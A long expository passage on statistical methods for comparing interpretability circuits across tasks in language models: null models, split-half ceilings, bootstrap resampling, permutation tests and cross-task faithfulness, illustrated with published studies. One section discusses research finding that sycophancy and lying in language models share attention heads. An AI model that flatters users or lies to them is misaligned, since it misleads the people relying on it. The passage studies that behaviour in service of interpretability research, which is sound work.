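Each added constraint rules out a possible false explanation, but it may also hide some of the sharing the researcher wants to detect. Ecologists have argued about this since Connor and Simberloff's 1979 paper, which responded to Jared Diamond's 1975 study of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Diamond had found that some pairs of species never lived on the same island, and he attributed this to competition. Connor and Simberloff replied that random colonization could produce many such patterns, given that some species are widespread and some islands have many species.

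Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected that the margins were not neutral. If competitors keep a bird off most islands, its total is low because of competition. A null model that preserves the total also preserves the effect of competition, so the real data look less unusual than they should. Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, named this problem the Narcissus effect. Gotelli explains that it leads researchers to accept a false null hypothesis. The opposite error, in which an algorithm rejects the null hypothesis even for random data, is called the Jack Horner effect.

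The same argument applies to circuits. Suppose ten tasks all depend on one copying mechanism made up of ten heads, and their circuits have nothing else in common. Each of these heads has a column total of ten, so the fixed-margin null keeps it in all ten circuits and reproduces all the sharing. A null that estimates each head's inclusion probability from the other tasks gives values close to 1, so the sharing again looks expected. Only the weaker nulls show more sharing than expected. A researcher who used a strict null would therefore find no evidence of reuse, even though every task uses the same mechanism.

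But the same table could arise without any common mechanism. The ten heads might do ten different jobs that almost any text requires, such as tracking position or attending to the first token. With a weak null, we would then mistake general importance for evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. Because the table is identical in both cases, telling them apart requires evidence about what the heads do.

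Diamond and Gilpin also complained of dilution. Most pairs of species are too different to compete, so an analysis of all pairs can hide competition among the few that might. According to Connor and colleagues, it has since become standard to restrict the test to related species or to species that feed in similar ways. For circuits, this is a reason to choose in advance the pairs of tasks expected to share a mechanism, instead of testing the average over all pairs.

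Connor and colleagues kept the unrelated species pairs as a comparison. In three groups of islands, related and unrelated pairs departed from the null model's predictions in similar ways. Connor and colleagues concluded that the same biological and environmental processes shaped both, and that few if any of the patterns could be due to competition. Likewise, if the overlap between related tasks exceeded a null model's prediction by no more than the overlap between unrelated tasks did, the excess would be poor evidence for a mechanism specific to the related tasks.

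Rejecting a null model is weaker evidence than it may seem. Colwell and Winkler, quoted in McClain et al. (2007), point out that the test compares data with patterns from "a particular model of the world", not with randomness in general. For example, rejecting a null model that preserves only layer still leaves component type, output size and general importance as possible explanations for the overlap.

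Gotelli argues that no single null model is correct and that weak and strict versions tend to give different results. The choice of null should therefore depend on the claim being tested. A strict null, such as one with fixed margins or inclusion probabilities from other tasks, is needed to show that two tasks share more components than most pairs do. A null that preserves only layer and type is more suitable for showing that a network reuses components at all, because a stricter one would already assume that reuse. Comparing several nulls shows how much of the overlap each preserved feature could explain.

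Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend testing null models on artificial tables with known amounts of pattern and randomness. For instance, suppose the circuits in the GPT-2 Medium example come from the unequal inclusion probabilities given earlier, so that any sharing is due to general importance. At the 5% level, a test against the uniform null would wrongly find excess sharing more than 99% of the time, compared with about half the time for the layer null and about 4% for the null based on other tasks. But if five more heads were then added to both circuits in place of less important ones, a test against the null based on other tasks would detect the real sharing only about 40% of the time.

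## Same-task and unrelated-task overlap as reference points

A null model gives the overlap expected by chance but does not show how high the overlap could go. Attribution scores are averages over a limited sample of prompts, so two circuits for the same task usually differ if they come from different prompts. For the same reason, two tasks that used exactly the same mechanism would also have different circuits.

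Real circuits can supply both a practical ceiling and a practical floor for overlap. The ceiling is split-half overlap, the overlap between two circuits found for the same task from separate halves of its data. The floor is the unrelated-task baseline, the overlap between circuits for tasks thought to need different mechanisms. Circuits for unrelated tasks already contain the network's generally important components and reflect any biases of the discovery method, so the researcher does not have to simulate either.

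### Why split-half overlap limits cross-task overlap

Let pᵢ be the chance that component i enters task A's circuit when a new sample of prompts supplies the data, and let qᵢ be the same chance for task B. Two independently found circuits for A share Σpᵢ² components on average, and two for B share Σqᵢ². A circuit for A and a circuit for B share Σpᵢqᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ √(Σ pᵢ² · Σ qᵢ²)

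The average number of components shared between the tasks therefore cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two same-task averages. If the circuits have equal average size, it reaches that limit only if each component is as likely to be selected on one task as on the other.

Suppose that every 20-head circuit for a task contains the same 10 heads, and that the other 10 are drawn at random from a pool of 40. Two circuits for this task share 10 + 40 × 0.25² = 12.5 heads on average, for an IoU of about 0.45. A circuit for a second task with the same probabilities for each head would also have an IoU of about 0.45 with a circuit for the first.

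### Five judgment tasks in five models

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits*, the study of models that grade text, report a null, cross-task overlaps and split-half overlaps together. Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, but the same model can give inconsistent grades when the answer format changes. Feldhus and colleagues wanted to know whether different grading tasks rely on a common internal judgment. They studied Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks:

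- CoLA: how grammatical is a sentence?
- MultiNLI: how consistent is a hypothesis with a premise?
- STS-B: how similar in meaning are two sentences?
- RewardBench: how helpful is a response to a user?
- Yelp: how positive is a customer review?

Every prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers paired prompts of equal length that called for opposite ratings and scored the edges with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). Unlike standard EAP, PEAP scores edges separately at each token and also scores the connections through which an attention head carries information from one token to another. A model needs such connections to compare a premise with a hypothesis. For a head that moves information from token i to token j,

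score = ± Aⱼᵢ · (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) · ∇ⱼE

Aⱼᵢ is the weight that the head at token j gives to token i. The vectors vᵢ and v′ᵢ are what the head reads from token i on the clean and corrupted prompts. E is the expected rating, the average of the ratings 1 to 5 weighted by the model's probabilities. ∇ⱼE is the gradient of E with respect to the head's output at token j. The sign is positive if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and negative if it has the lower, so that the two kinds of pair do not cancel out.

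To measure split-half overlap, the researchers randomly split each task's prompt pairs in half, found a circuit from each half and calculated the edge IoU. They ranked edges by position but ignored position when comparing circuits. They repeated this with ten splits and used the same number of pairs for every model, which left roughly 70 to 95 pairs in each half. The table gives the mean percentage IoU for the top 100 edges.

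| Model | CoLA | MultiNLI | STS-B | RewardBench | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | – | 77 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | 68 | 74 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35 | 65 | 77 | 26 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 31 | 59 | 29 | 34 |

Random edges from the same pool had an IoU of 0.5% to 6.8%, so all these values are above chance. But the ceiling varies a lot. A cross-task IoU of 30% would be less than half the ceiling for CoLA and STS-B in Qwen2.5-7B, but close to the ceiling for most tasks in Gemma-3-27B.

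Feldhus and colleagues also rephrased the prompts for CoLA, MultiNLI and STS-B in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. As reference points for these comparisons, they give 0.7% to 5% for random edges, 24% to 49% for different judgment tasks, and 65% to 80% for split halves. The split-half IoU for CoLA in Gemma-3-12B falls below that last range, at 35% for the top 100 edges.

Rewording the instruction gave circuits that overlapped the originals by 53% to 75% at the top 200 edges. In Gemma-3-12B, the original and reworded CoLA circuits had an IoU of 56% at the top 100, well above the split-half value, probably because both used the full set of sentences, while the split halves used different sentences and only half as many. Split-half overlap is therefore a ceiling only for comparisons with equally noisy data.

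### Noise or redundancy

The larger Gemma model had lower split-half overlap than the smaller one on MultiNLI and STS-B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a large model can compute a judgment through several equivalent paths, the circuits found on different halves of the data may include different paths, so their edges will differ even though the mechanism is the same. They point out that Gemma-3-27B's split-half node IoU (65% for CoLA and 67% for STS-B) was much higher than its edge IoU.

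This explanation is plausible, but node IoU usually exceeds edge IoU anyway, and noisy scores could produce the same pattern. More data would help distinguish the two explanations, because it reduces noise but does not remove redundant paths. On Yelp, Gemma-3-12B's split-half IoU rose from 22% with 145 pairs to 47% with 500, so noise caused much of the disagreement there.

A high split-half overlap does not show that a circuit explains the behaviour, because a method that selected the same irrelevant edges every time would have a split-half IoU of 1.

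Feldhus and colleagues therefore also intervened on the shared parts. For each data set, they found a second circuit for a version that asked for a category, such as "Yes" or "No". They called the components shared by the rating and category circuits the "Latent Evaluator". They copied the activations of these components from a prompt that deserved a high rating into a category prompt that called for a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer to positive in at least 99% of cases on MultiNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of cases on STS-B but fewer than 1% on MultiNLI.

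The Qwen result is good evidence that the shared components carry a judgment that both formats can use. The failures are harder to interpret. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the model's last stage could not convert the copied signal into one of MultiNLI's three competing labels, but the signal itself may depend on the format.

### Rescaling the overlap

The general form of Kuncheva's index, with split-half overlap as the maximum, puts cross-task overlap on a common scale:

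rescaled overlap = (cross-task − null) / (split-half − null)

The result is 1 if the two tasks overlap as much as each overlaps with itself. If their split-half values differ, the geometric mean of those values is a reasonable ceiling, given the inequality above.

In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for MultiNLI and STS-B had an edge IoU of 0.421 at the top 200 edges. Their split-half IoUs were 0.648 and 0.772, with a geometric mean of 0.707. With a null of 0.05, the rescaled overlap is

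(0.421 − 0.05) / (0.707 − 0.05) = 0.56

These split-half values are for the top 100 edges, so the comparison is imperfect. For nodes, the split-half and cross-task values both use the top 200 edges. The study does not report a random node IoU for split halves, but its comparisons of attribution methods imply a null of about 0.10. The table also includes CoLA and MultiNLI in the same model.

| | MultiNLI and STS-B | CoLA and MultiNLI |
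|---|---|---|
| Cross-task edge IoU | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Split-half edge IoUs | 0.65 and 0.77 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Rescaled edge overlap | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Cross-task node IoU | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Split-half node IoUs | 0.76 and 0.81 | 0.62 and 0.76 |
| Rescaled node overlap | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Of the two pairs, CoLA and MultiNLI have the lower raw overlap but the higher rescaled overlap, because CoLA's circuit overlaps MultiNLI's about as much as one CoLA circuit overlaps another. Much of the apparent difference between the CoLA and MultiNLI circuits may therefore be noise in finding the CoLA circuit.

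The rescaled value is unstable when the ceiling is close to the null. With a null of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.10, a change of 0.01 in the cross-task IoU would change the rescaled value by 0.2. The rescaled value also depends on the overlap measure. For MultiNLI and STS-B, converting the edge IoUs to Dice coefficients before rescaling gives 0.68 instead of 0.56. Researchers should therefore also report the null, the ceiling and the cross-task overlap.

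### Correcting for half-sized data

Each split-half circuit comes from half of the data, so it is noisier than a circuit from all of it. A split-half ceiling is therefore too low for comparing two tasks' full-data circuits, and using it makes the rescaled overlap too high.

Psychologists have the same problem when they estimate a test's reliability by correlating people's scores on its two halves. Their standard solution is the Spearman–Brown correction. For example, *splithalf* describes an R package that splits the data from a cognitive task into random halves many times, correlates the two halves each time and applies this correction.

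The formula follows from a simple model of attribution scores. Suppose that each component's estimated score is its true score plus independent noise. Let V be the variance of the true scores across components, and let s be the variance of the noise when all the data are used. Two full-sized samples would give scores with a correlation of r = V/(V + s). Halving the data doubles the noise variance, so two halves have a correlation of h = V/(V + 2s). Eliminating V and s gives

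r = 2h / (1 + h)

A split-half correlation of h = 0.60 implies a full-data correlation of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. For m times as much data as in one half, the formula is r = mh / (1 + (m − 1)h).

Feldhus and colleagues apply this correction to IoU when they compare circuits layer by layer. This can only be approximate, because IoU is not a correlation. Two random circuits that each contain half of a network have an expected IoU of about 0.33, which the formula would raise to 0.50, but more data would not increase the overlap if the scores were pure noise. For m = 2, the corrected IoU equals the Dice coefficient of the two half-data circuits, 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), whether or not doubling the data has any effect.

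The approximation may still be useful when chance overlap is small. For Yelp in Gemma-3-12B, the amount of data rose by a factor of 500/145 = 3.45. The formula predicts that the IoU would rise from 0.224 to 0.50, and the observed value was 0.465. The error was modest, but a single case is weak evidence.

The correction would lower the rescaled edge overlap in the worked example from 0.56 to 0.44. The split halves for MultiNLI had 93 pairs each, while the full circuit may have used as many as 500. STS-B had about 94 pairs per half and 189 in all. With these counts, the corrected ceilings would be about 0.91 for MultiNLI and 0.87 for STS-B.

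A better solution is to use half of the data for the cross-task comparison too. The two halves of task A's data give circuits A1 and A2, and the two halves of task B's data give B1 and B2. The cross-task value is the average overlap across the four pairs that contain one circuit from each task. The ceiling comes from the overlap of A1 with A2 and of B1 with B2. If the tasks have equal numbers of prompts, every circuit is computed from the same amount of data, so no correction is needed.

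### Bootstrap resampling

A bootstrap is another way to measure sampling noise. It draws prompts at random, with replacement, from the original data set until the new set is the same size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) did this 100 times for each task and found an EAP-IG circuit from each resample. The table gives the average edge IoU over all pairs of resamples.

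| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall average was 0.56. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, all 100 resamples gave the same circuit, but circuits for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model shared about half of their edges.

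Part of the instability comes from the prompts themselves. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 Small on individual prompts, without EAP's gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise.

The circuits in the Llama models were also very small, which makes IoU volatile. In the instruction-tuned model, a typical EAP-IG configuration gave an IOI circuit of seven edges. If two such circuits differ by one edge, their IoU is 6/8 = 0.75. The bootstrapped IOI circuits in this model also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

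Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Two different seven-edge circuits can't reach 0.8 even if they share six edges, so a single threshold is stricter for small circuits.

Bootstrap resamples agree more closely than split halves because they all come from the same prompts and so share the same sampling error. Under the simple noise model, if two fresh full-sized samples would give scores with a correlation of r, the expected correlation is about 1/(2 − r) between two bootstrap resamples and r/(2 − r) between two split halves. For r = 0.6, the bootstrap gives 0.71 and split halves give 0.43. If the scores are pure noise, split halves have a correlation of 0, but bootstrap resamples still have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher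 who uses the bootstrap as a ceiling may therefore set it too high.

New data should therefore give slightly less stable circuits than the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits were more stable, with an average IoU of 0.79 for newly generated data sets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but a difference in the size or composition of the data sets seems more likely. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but only 15% with new data sets, which is hard to explain by resampling alone.

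Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. Split-half overlap can miss non-identifiability. If a network has two equally good circuits for a task and the search always finds the same one, the split-half overlap will be 1.

### Variation between attribution methods

Changing the discovery method can matter even more than resampling the data. Li and Subramani compared the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for each of their tasks. For heads and MLP blocks, the average IoU between the two methods' circuits for the same task was 0.23, while the average between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks was 0.56. An EAP-IG circuit for addition would thus typically overlap more with an EAP-IG circuit for science questions than with a RelP circuit for addition.

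The many MLP blocks in EAP-IG circuits help explain this, since they raise the overlap between tasks but not necessarily the overlap with RelP. The two methods also rank components differently, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 between their scores for the same example. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task for whole components, but the reverse was true for neurons. Neuron circuits had an IoU of 0.16 between methods on the same task, and an IoU near zero for most pairs of different tasks.

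Feldhus and colleagues found better agreement between PEAP and a variant that uses RelP's rules for the backward pass. The two methods' top 200 edges for the same task had an average IoU of 0.42, which is still within the range of 0.24 to 0.49 for different tasks under PEAP. For MultiNLI they also tried ACDC, an older method that tests each edge with a separate run of the model. Its circuits had average edge IoUs of only 0.02 to 0.05 with those from the other two methods, but this comparison used just ten pairs of prompts.

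The choice of method also changes the cross-task overlap. In Gemma-3-12B, six pairs of tasks had edge IoUs of 16% to 42% under PEAP and 52% to 57% under the variant. Without split-half values for the variant, it is unclear whether its overlap is higher because it finds more real sharing, is less noisy or favours the same edges on every task.

Low overlap between one task's published circuit and another task's circuit from a different method may therefore reflect the methods rather than a difference between the tasks. When both tasks' circuits come from one method, the split-half ceiling is still the right reference point, and between-method overlap is more useful for checking whether the ranking of task pairs stays the same across methods.

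### Choosing the unrelated tasks

One can set a floor by replacing the null in the rescaling formula with the average overlap for unrelated tasks. This makes the test more demanding, because a value of 0 then means that two tasks share only as much as unrelated tasks do on average. In the two Gemma 2 models that Li and Subramani studied, the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI, two unrelated tasks, were identical, so no related pair could have exceeded a baseline set by that pair.

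Researchers usually judge whether tasks are unrelated by what a person must do to solve them, but a network may solve them differently. For example, copying a name and answering a multiple-choice question look different but may both require finding an earlier word. The baseline will be too high, and may hide real reuse, if the control tasks share the mechanism under test, and too low if they differ from the main tasks in irrelevant ways.

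The judge-circuits study's range of 24% to 49% is for related judgment tasks, so it is not an unrelated-task baseline. For a comparison outside judgment, Feldhus and colleagues found circuits for two sets of factual questions: CREAK, which asks whether a claim is true, and StrategyQA, which requires some reasoning from facts. They measured how much each circuit contained of the Latent Evaluator common to CoLA, MultiNLI and STS-B. For random sets of the same size, the figure was about 5%.

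| | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 71–92% | 36–64% |
| StrategyQA | 53–94% | 76–90% |

The ranges cover two sample sizes and two circuit sizes. Feldhus and colleagues interpret the CREAK result as evidence that judgment and factual knowledge are more entangled in the Gemma model. They suggest StrategyQA overlaps heavily in both models because its questions also require evaluation. That may well be true, but if high overlap is a reason to reclassify a control task as related, no result could count against the original claim.

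It is better to fix the list of unrelated tasks before finding any circuits. People who have not seen the overlaps could rate how similar each pair of tasks is. The researcher could also report the overlap for every unrelated pair instead of only the average. The model also needs to be able to do the control tasks.

### Prompt format

Circuits for different tasks can also overlap because the prompts look alike. All five rating prompts in the judge-circuits study contained the phrase "On a scale of 1 to 5" and ended with "Rating:". The tasks' circuits could therefore share edges that process the scale or prepare the model to output a digit, even if the judgments had nothing in common.

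The study has evidence that format affects circuit overlap. In the last layers, the rating circuit for STS-B overlapped more with the rating circuits for CoLA, MultiNLI and RewardBench than with the category circuit for STS-B itself. Changing the question thus preserved more of the late edges than changing the format did. Rewording the instruction and also renaming the prompt's fields, such as replacing "Sentence:" with "Input:", lowered the overlap with the original circuit by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instruction alone. For STS-B in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap dropped to 18% at the top 50 edges, no higher than the overlap between different tasks.

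A fair baseline therefore needs unrelated tasks in the same format as the related ones. For a claim about judgment, one could ask the model to rate from 1 to 5 how many animals a passage mentions, using the same layout and final word as the judgment tasks. Writing every task in two formats is better still, because it allows separate estimates of the overlap due to format and to content.

### Permuting task labels

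Suppose a researcher wants to know whether circuits for related tasks overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. Ten tasks in two groups of five give 45 pairs, of which 20 are within a group and 25 are between groups. A standard t-test would treat the 45 overlap values as independent, but they come from only ten circuits, each of which appears in nine pairs.

This can create misleading differences between groups. In their study of formal and functional language tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 for the other kinds of pair. Suppose one formal task's circuit had an IoU 0.10 higher than usual with every other circuit. It is in four of the ten formal pairs, so it would raise their mean by 0.04 without changing the mean for functional pairs. A single unusual circuit could therefore produce a difference of this size.

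The solution is to shuffle the task labels instead of the pairs:

1. Calculate the overlap of every pair of circuits and keep these values fixed.
2. Calculate the test statistic, such as the mean overlap within groups minus the mean overlap between groups.
3. Reassign the ten tasks to two groups of five and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, with a statistic at least as large as the real value.

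Each circuit keeps all nine of its overlaps when it moves to another group, so the shuffled data have the same dependence between pairs as the real data. The test also doesn't require a model of what random circuits look like. It is a form of the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel proposed in 1967 to study whether cases of a disease cluster in space and time. Social network researchers call essentially the same method the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP).

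The number of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to label ten tasks as five formal and five functional, so p cannot fall below 1/252 ≈ 0.004. Reaching that minimum requires a statistic that treats the two groups differently, such as the mean for formal pairs minus the mean for pairs that mix the groups. If the statistic pools the pairs within both groups, swapping the groups' names does not change its value, so the 252 labellings give only 126 distinct divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 1/126 ≈ 0.008.

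Smaller studies may be unable to reach significance. The six tasks that Li and Subramani used form three natural pairs. There are only 15 ways to divide six tasks into three pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15 ≈ 0.07. Averaging the overlaps over several models reduces noise but does not lower this limit, because each shuffle must rearrange the tasks in the same way in every model.

Graded ratings of task similarity allow a finer test. The researcher correlates the table of ratings with the table of overlaps, then repeatedly shuffles the tasks in one table and recomputes the correlation. Ten tasks have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but a random sample of several thousand is enough in practice.

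A significant result shows that the grouping predicts overlap, but not why. If all the formal tasks used one prompt format and all the functional tasks used another, format alone could produce a significant result. So could differences in circuit size. One remedy is to allow only shuffles that keep the suspected cause fixed, such as exchanging tasks that share a format.

The same approach can test the effect of format. With one rating circuit and one category circuit for each of five data sets, a researcher can swap the two labels within any data set and test whether circuits with the same format overlap more across data sets than circuits with different formats. Only 16 of the 2⁵ = 32 labellings are distinct, because swapping the labels in all five data sets keeps the same circuits grouped together. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.06, and a sixth data set would lower it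 to about 0.03.

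## Whether overlap above chance shows a shared mechanism

Suppose that two circuits share more components than every suitable null model predicts. Researchers often conclude that the network uses one mechanism for both tasks, meaning that the same units read the same kind of information, transform it in the same way and pass it on. This argument has three premises:

1. The overlap exceeds a null model that accounts for circuit size, layer, component type and general importance.
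2. The circuits are stable enough to compare, so two searches for the same task give similar results.
3. A unit that belongs to both circuits does the same work on both tasks.

If all three premises hold, the tasks share a mechanism, at least for the steps that the shared units carry out. Null models address the first premise, and split-half comparisons address the second. Neither addresses the third, because an overlap statistic depends only on which units matter, not on what they do.

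### Overlap combined with interventions

The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from studies that also tested the third premise. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to behave on Colored Objects as they do on IOI, and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. Feldhus and colleagues copied the activations of shared components from rating prompts to category prompts, which usually switched Qwen2.5-7B's answer.

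Both studies used what a component does in one setting to predict the effect of an intervention in another. If the circuits had overlapped only by chance, these predictions would probably have failed. The overlap was useful for choosing where to intervene. Whether it could have shown a shared mechanism without the intervention depends on how often shared components do different things in different settings.

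### Shared heads with different outputs

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that sycophancy and lying share most of their top heads, and that the effects of individual edges on the two tasks have a correlation above 0.97. This correlation is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a count of shared heads, because it suggests that the heads interact in much the same way on both tasks. However, a few edges with very large effects can produce a high correlation between almost any two tasks, so the figure would be more informative if the same correlation were also computed for an unrelated task.

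The study also looked at opinion agreement, in which a model agrees with a user on a question that has no factual answer. Opinion agreement uses the same heads as sycophancy, but the heads write in a nearly orthogonal direction (cosine below 0.14), which a count of shared heads would not reveal. A later component that reads only the sycophancy direction would receive less than 14% of the opinion signal's strength.

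A head can perform the same operation and still write different outputs. For example, a head that copies names adds one vector for "Mary" and another for "Robert". The sycophancy heads might likewise perform one general operation, such as passing on information about the user's statement, on different content. The nearly orthogonal directions are evidence against the narrower claim that the heads write a single "agree with the user" signal on both tasks.

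*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a similar case from work by Franco and colleagues on IOI, in which the same name-mover head kept its general role across prompt templates but carried different internal signals. Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes it, so anyone claiming reuse should specify whether the tasks share the heads, the operation or the signal.

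### Removing another task's circuit

If two tasks rely on different mechanisms, removing a task's own circuit should hurt it more than removing the other task's circuit. Li and Subramani measured this difference in performance loss on their six tasks. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, it was only 0.7 points when EAP-IG selected the components and 5.4 points when RelP did. For neuron circuits, it was 27 to 29 points.

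The small differences may mean that component circuits reveal little about how the model does any particular task. Li and Subramani offer another interpretation, that the network might use the same components for the same broad functions on many tasks. The circuits would then correctly identify what each task needs, and the overlap would reflect real sharing that isn't specific to any pair of tasks.

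The ablations cannot show whether the circuits share a mechanism, partly because removing one of two nearly identical circuits, such as those for Boolean Logic and IOI in the Gemma 2 models, is nearly the same as removing the other. They could also miss a difference if removing either circuit leaves the model unable to do any task. Removing only the components that belong to one circuit and not the other would be more informative. If that hurt the first task much more than the second, the circuits would contain something task-specific despite their overlap.

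The neuron results show that task-specific parts exist at a finer level. Neuron circuits vary a lot between examples of one task, but random variation would not make a task depend so much more on its own circuit than on other circuits. If two tasks use largely different neurons inside a shared MLP block, the third premise is false for that block.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Another test is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Hanna and colleagues proposed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, where they first raised the problem that overlap might not predict function. Cross-task faithfulness, F(A → B), is the faithfulness of task A's circuit when it runs on task B. The clean and corrupted signals come from task B's prompts, so only the choice of edges comes from task A.

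Hanna and colleagues applied the test to nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness. Cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node IoU and 0.83 with edge IoU. These correlations are high, but pairs at the extremes can account for much of them, because circuits with little overlap usually fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually succeed.

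Moderate overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reached only 0.20 on hypernymy. IoU is the same in both directions, so it could not predict both results by itself. Two variants of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar node IoU of 0.64, but each circuit did well on the other's task.

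Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, a directional measure. It captured the wide reach of the large hypernymy circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as hypernymy and Greater-Than.

Overlap can fail to predict function even when both circuits are for the same task. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For Greater-Than, the corresponding faithfulness was 51%. One cause is that overlap measures count all shared units equally, although some are indispensable. EAP circuits for subject-verb agreement failed until they had 1,000 edges, probably because the smaller ones lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

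Cross-task faithfulness can be low even when two tasks share most of a mechanism, because it tests whether one task's circuit is enough for the other task. Suppose two tasks each need four steps and share three of them. A circuit for the first task lacks the second task's remaining step, so its faithfulness on the second task may be close to zero.

### Formal and functional language tasks

In Hanna and colleagues' later study of formal and functional language tasks, edge IoUs did not separate the two groups of tasks, but cross-task faithfulness did to some extent.

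| Circuit and task | Median edge IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The researchers also grouped tasks according to which circuits performed them best. The five formal tasks formed one cluster, and the two capital tasks formed a pair. Greater-Than, IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking fell outside the formal cluster. If the labels of the 11 tasks were shuffled at random, the probability that the five formal labels would match a given cluster of five is 1 in 462. Circuit size is also an unlikely explanation, because the formal group contains both the small circuit for subject-verb agreement and the large one for hypernymy. Node and neuron circuits separated the formal tasks from the others even more clearly.

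This is reasonable evidence that formal tasks have something in common that edge overlap missed. But the median is only 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the performance gap on another formal task, far less than it would if formal tasks shared a single mechanism.

Conversely, IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking had some of the highest edge overlaps in the study but formed a much less distinct group by cross-task faithfulness. These tasks may share intermediate steps, but each may also need something the other tasks' circuits lack.

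Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness because it gives more weight to edges with larger effects. But they note that a circuit can score well by including the edges that help on the other task and leaving out those that work against the right answer, even though both kinds of edge are part of the mechanism.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits that look different but work equally well on each other's inputs. In the main task, the model had to copy a target token from earlier in a random sequence. The prompt contained five tokens, the target, ten distractors and then the first five tokens again. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control group with tokens from all four.

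In each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, they found three circuits per group, each from a separate sample of prompts. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different groups had an average edge IoU of only 0.37, but the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own group's inputs and 86% on the other groups'.

Circuit size does not explain this success. The edges common to all five groups reached 12% accuracy by themselves. Adding the rest of one group's circuit raised this to the 88% and 86% above, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only one percentage point. The paper describes the added edges as specific to one band, but the accuracies imply that they were everything in the circuit outside the common core. Edges found in at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

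An IoU of 0.37 seems low, but circuits from separate samples of the same band had an IoU of only 0.385. With these values as the cross-condition overlap and the ceiling, and a chance level of 0.014, the rescaled overlap is

(0.366 − 0.014) / (0.385 − 0.014) = 0.95

The circuits for different bands were therefore almost as similar as the search method allowed. A researcher who checked the second premise would not have taken the raw IoU as evidence that the mechanisms differed.

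The paper describes IoU and transfer as nearly uncorrelated within each model. This is evidence against using small differences in overlap to predict function, but weaker evidence about large differences. Within a model, the circuits all came from one task and had similar overlaps, and nearly all transferred well. With so little variation in either quantity, even a real relationship could be hard to detect.

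The researchers also copied internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The copying worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in compatible ways across bands, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model computes it the same way.

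To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a check that the rules used different components. Removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized rule, while removing MLP blocks impaired the memorized rule but not copying.

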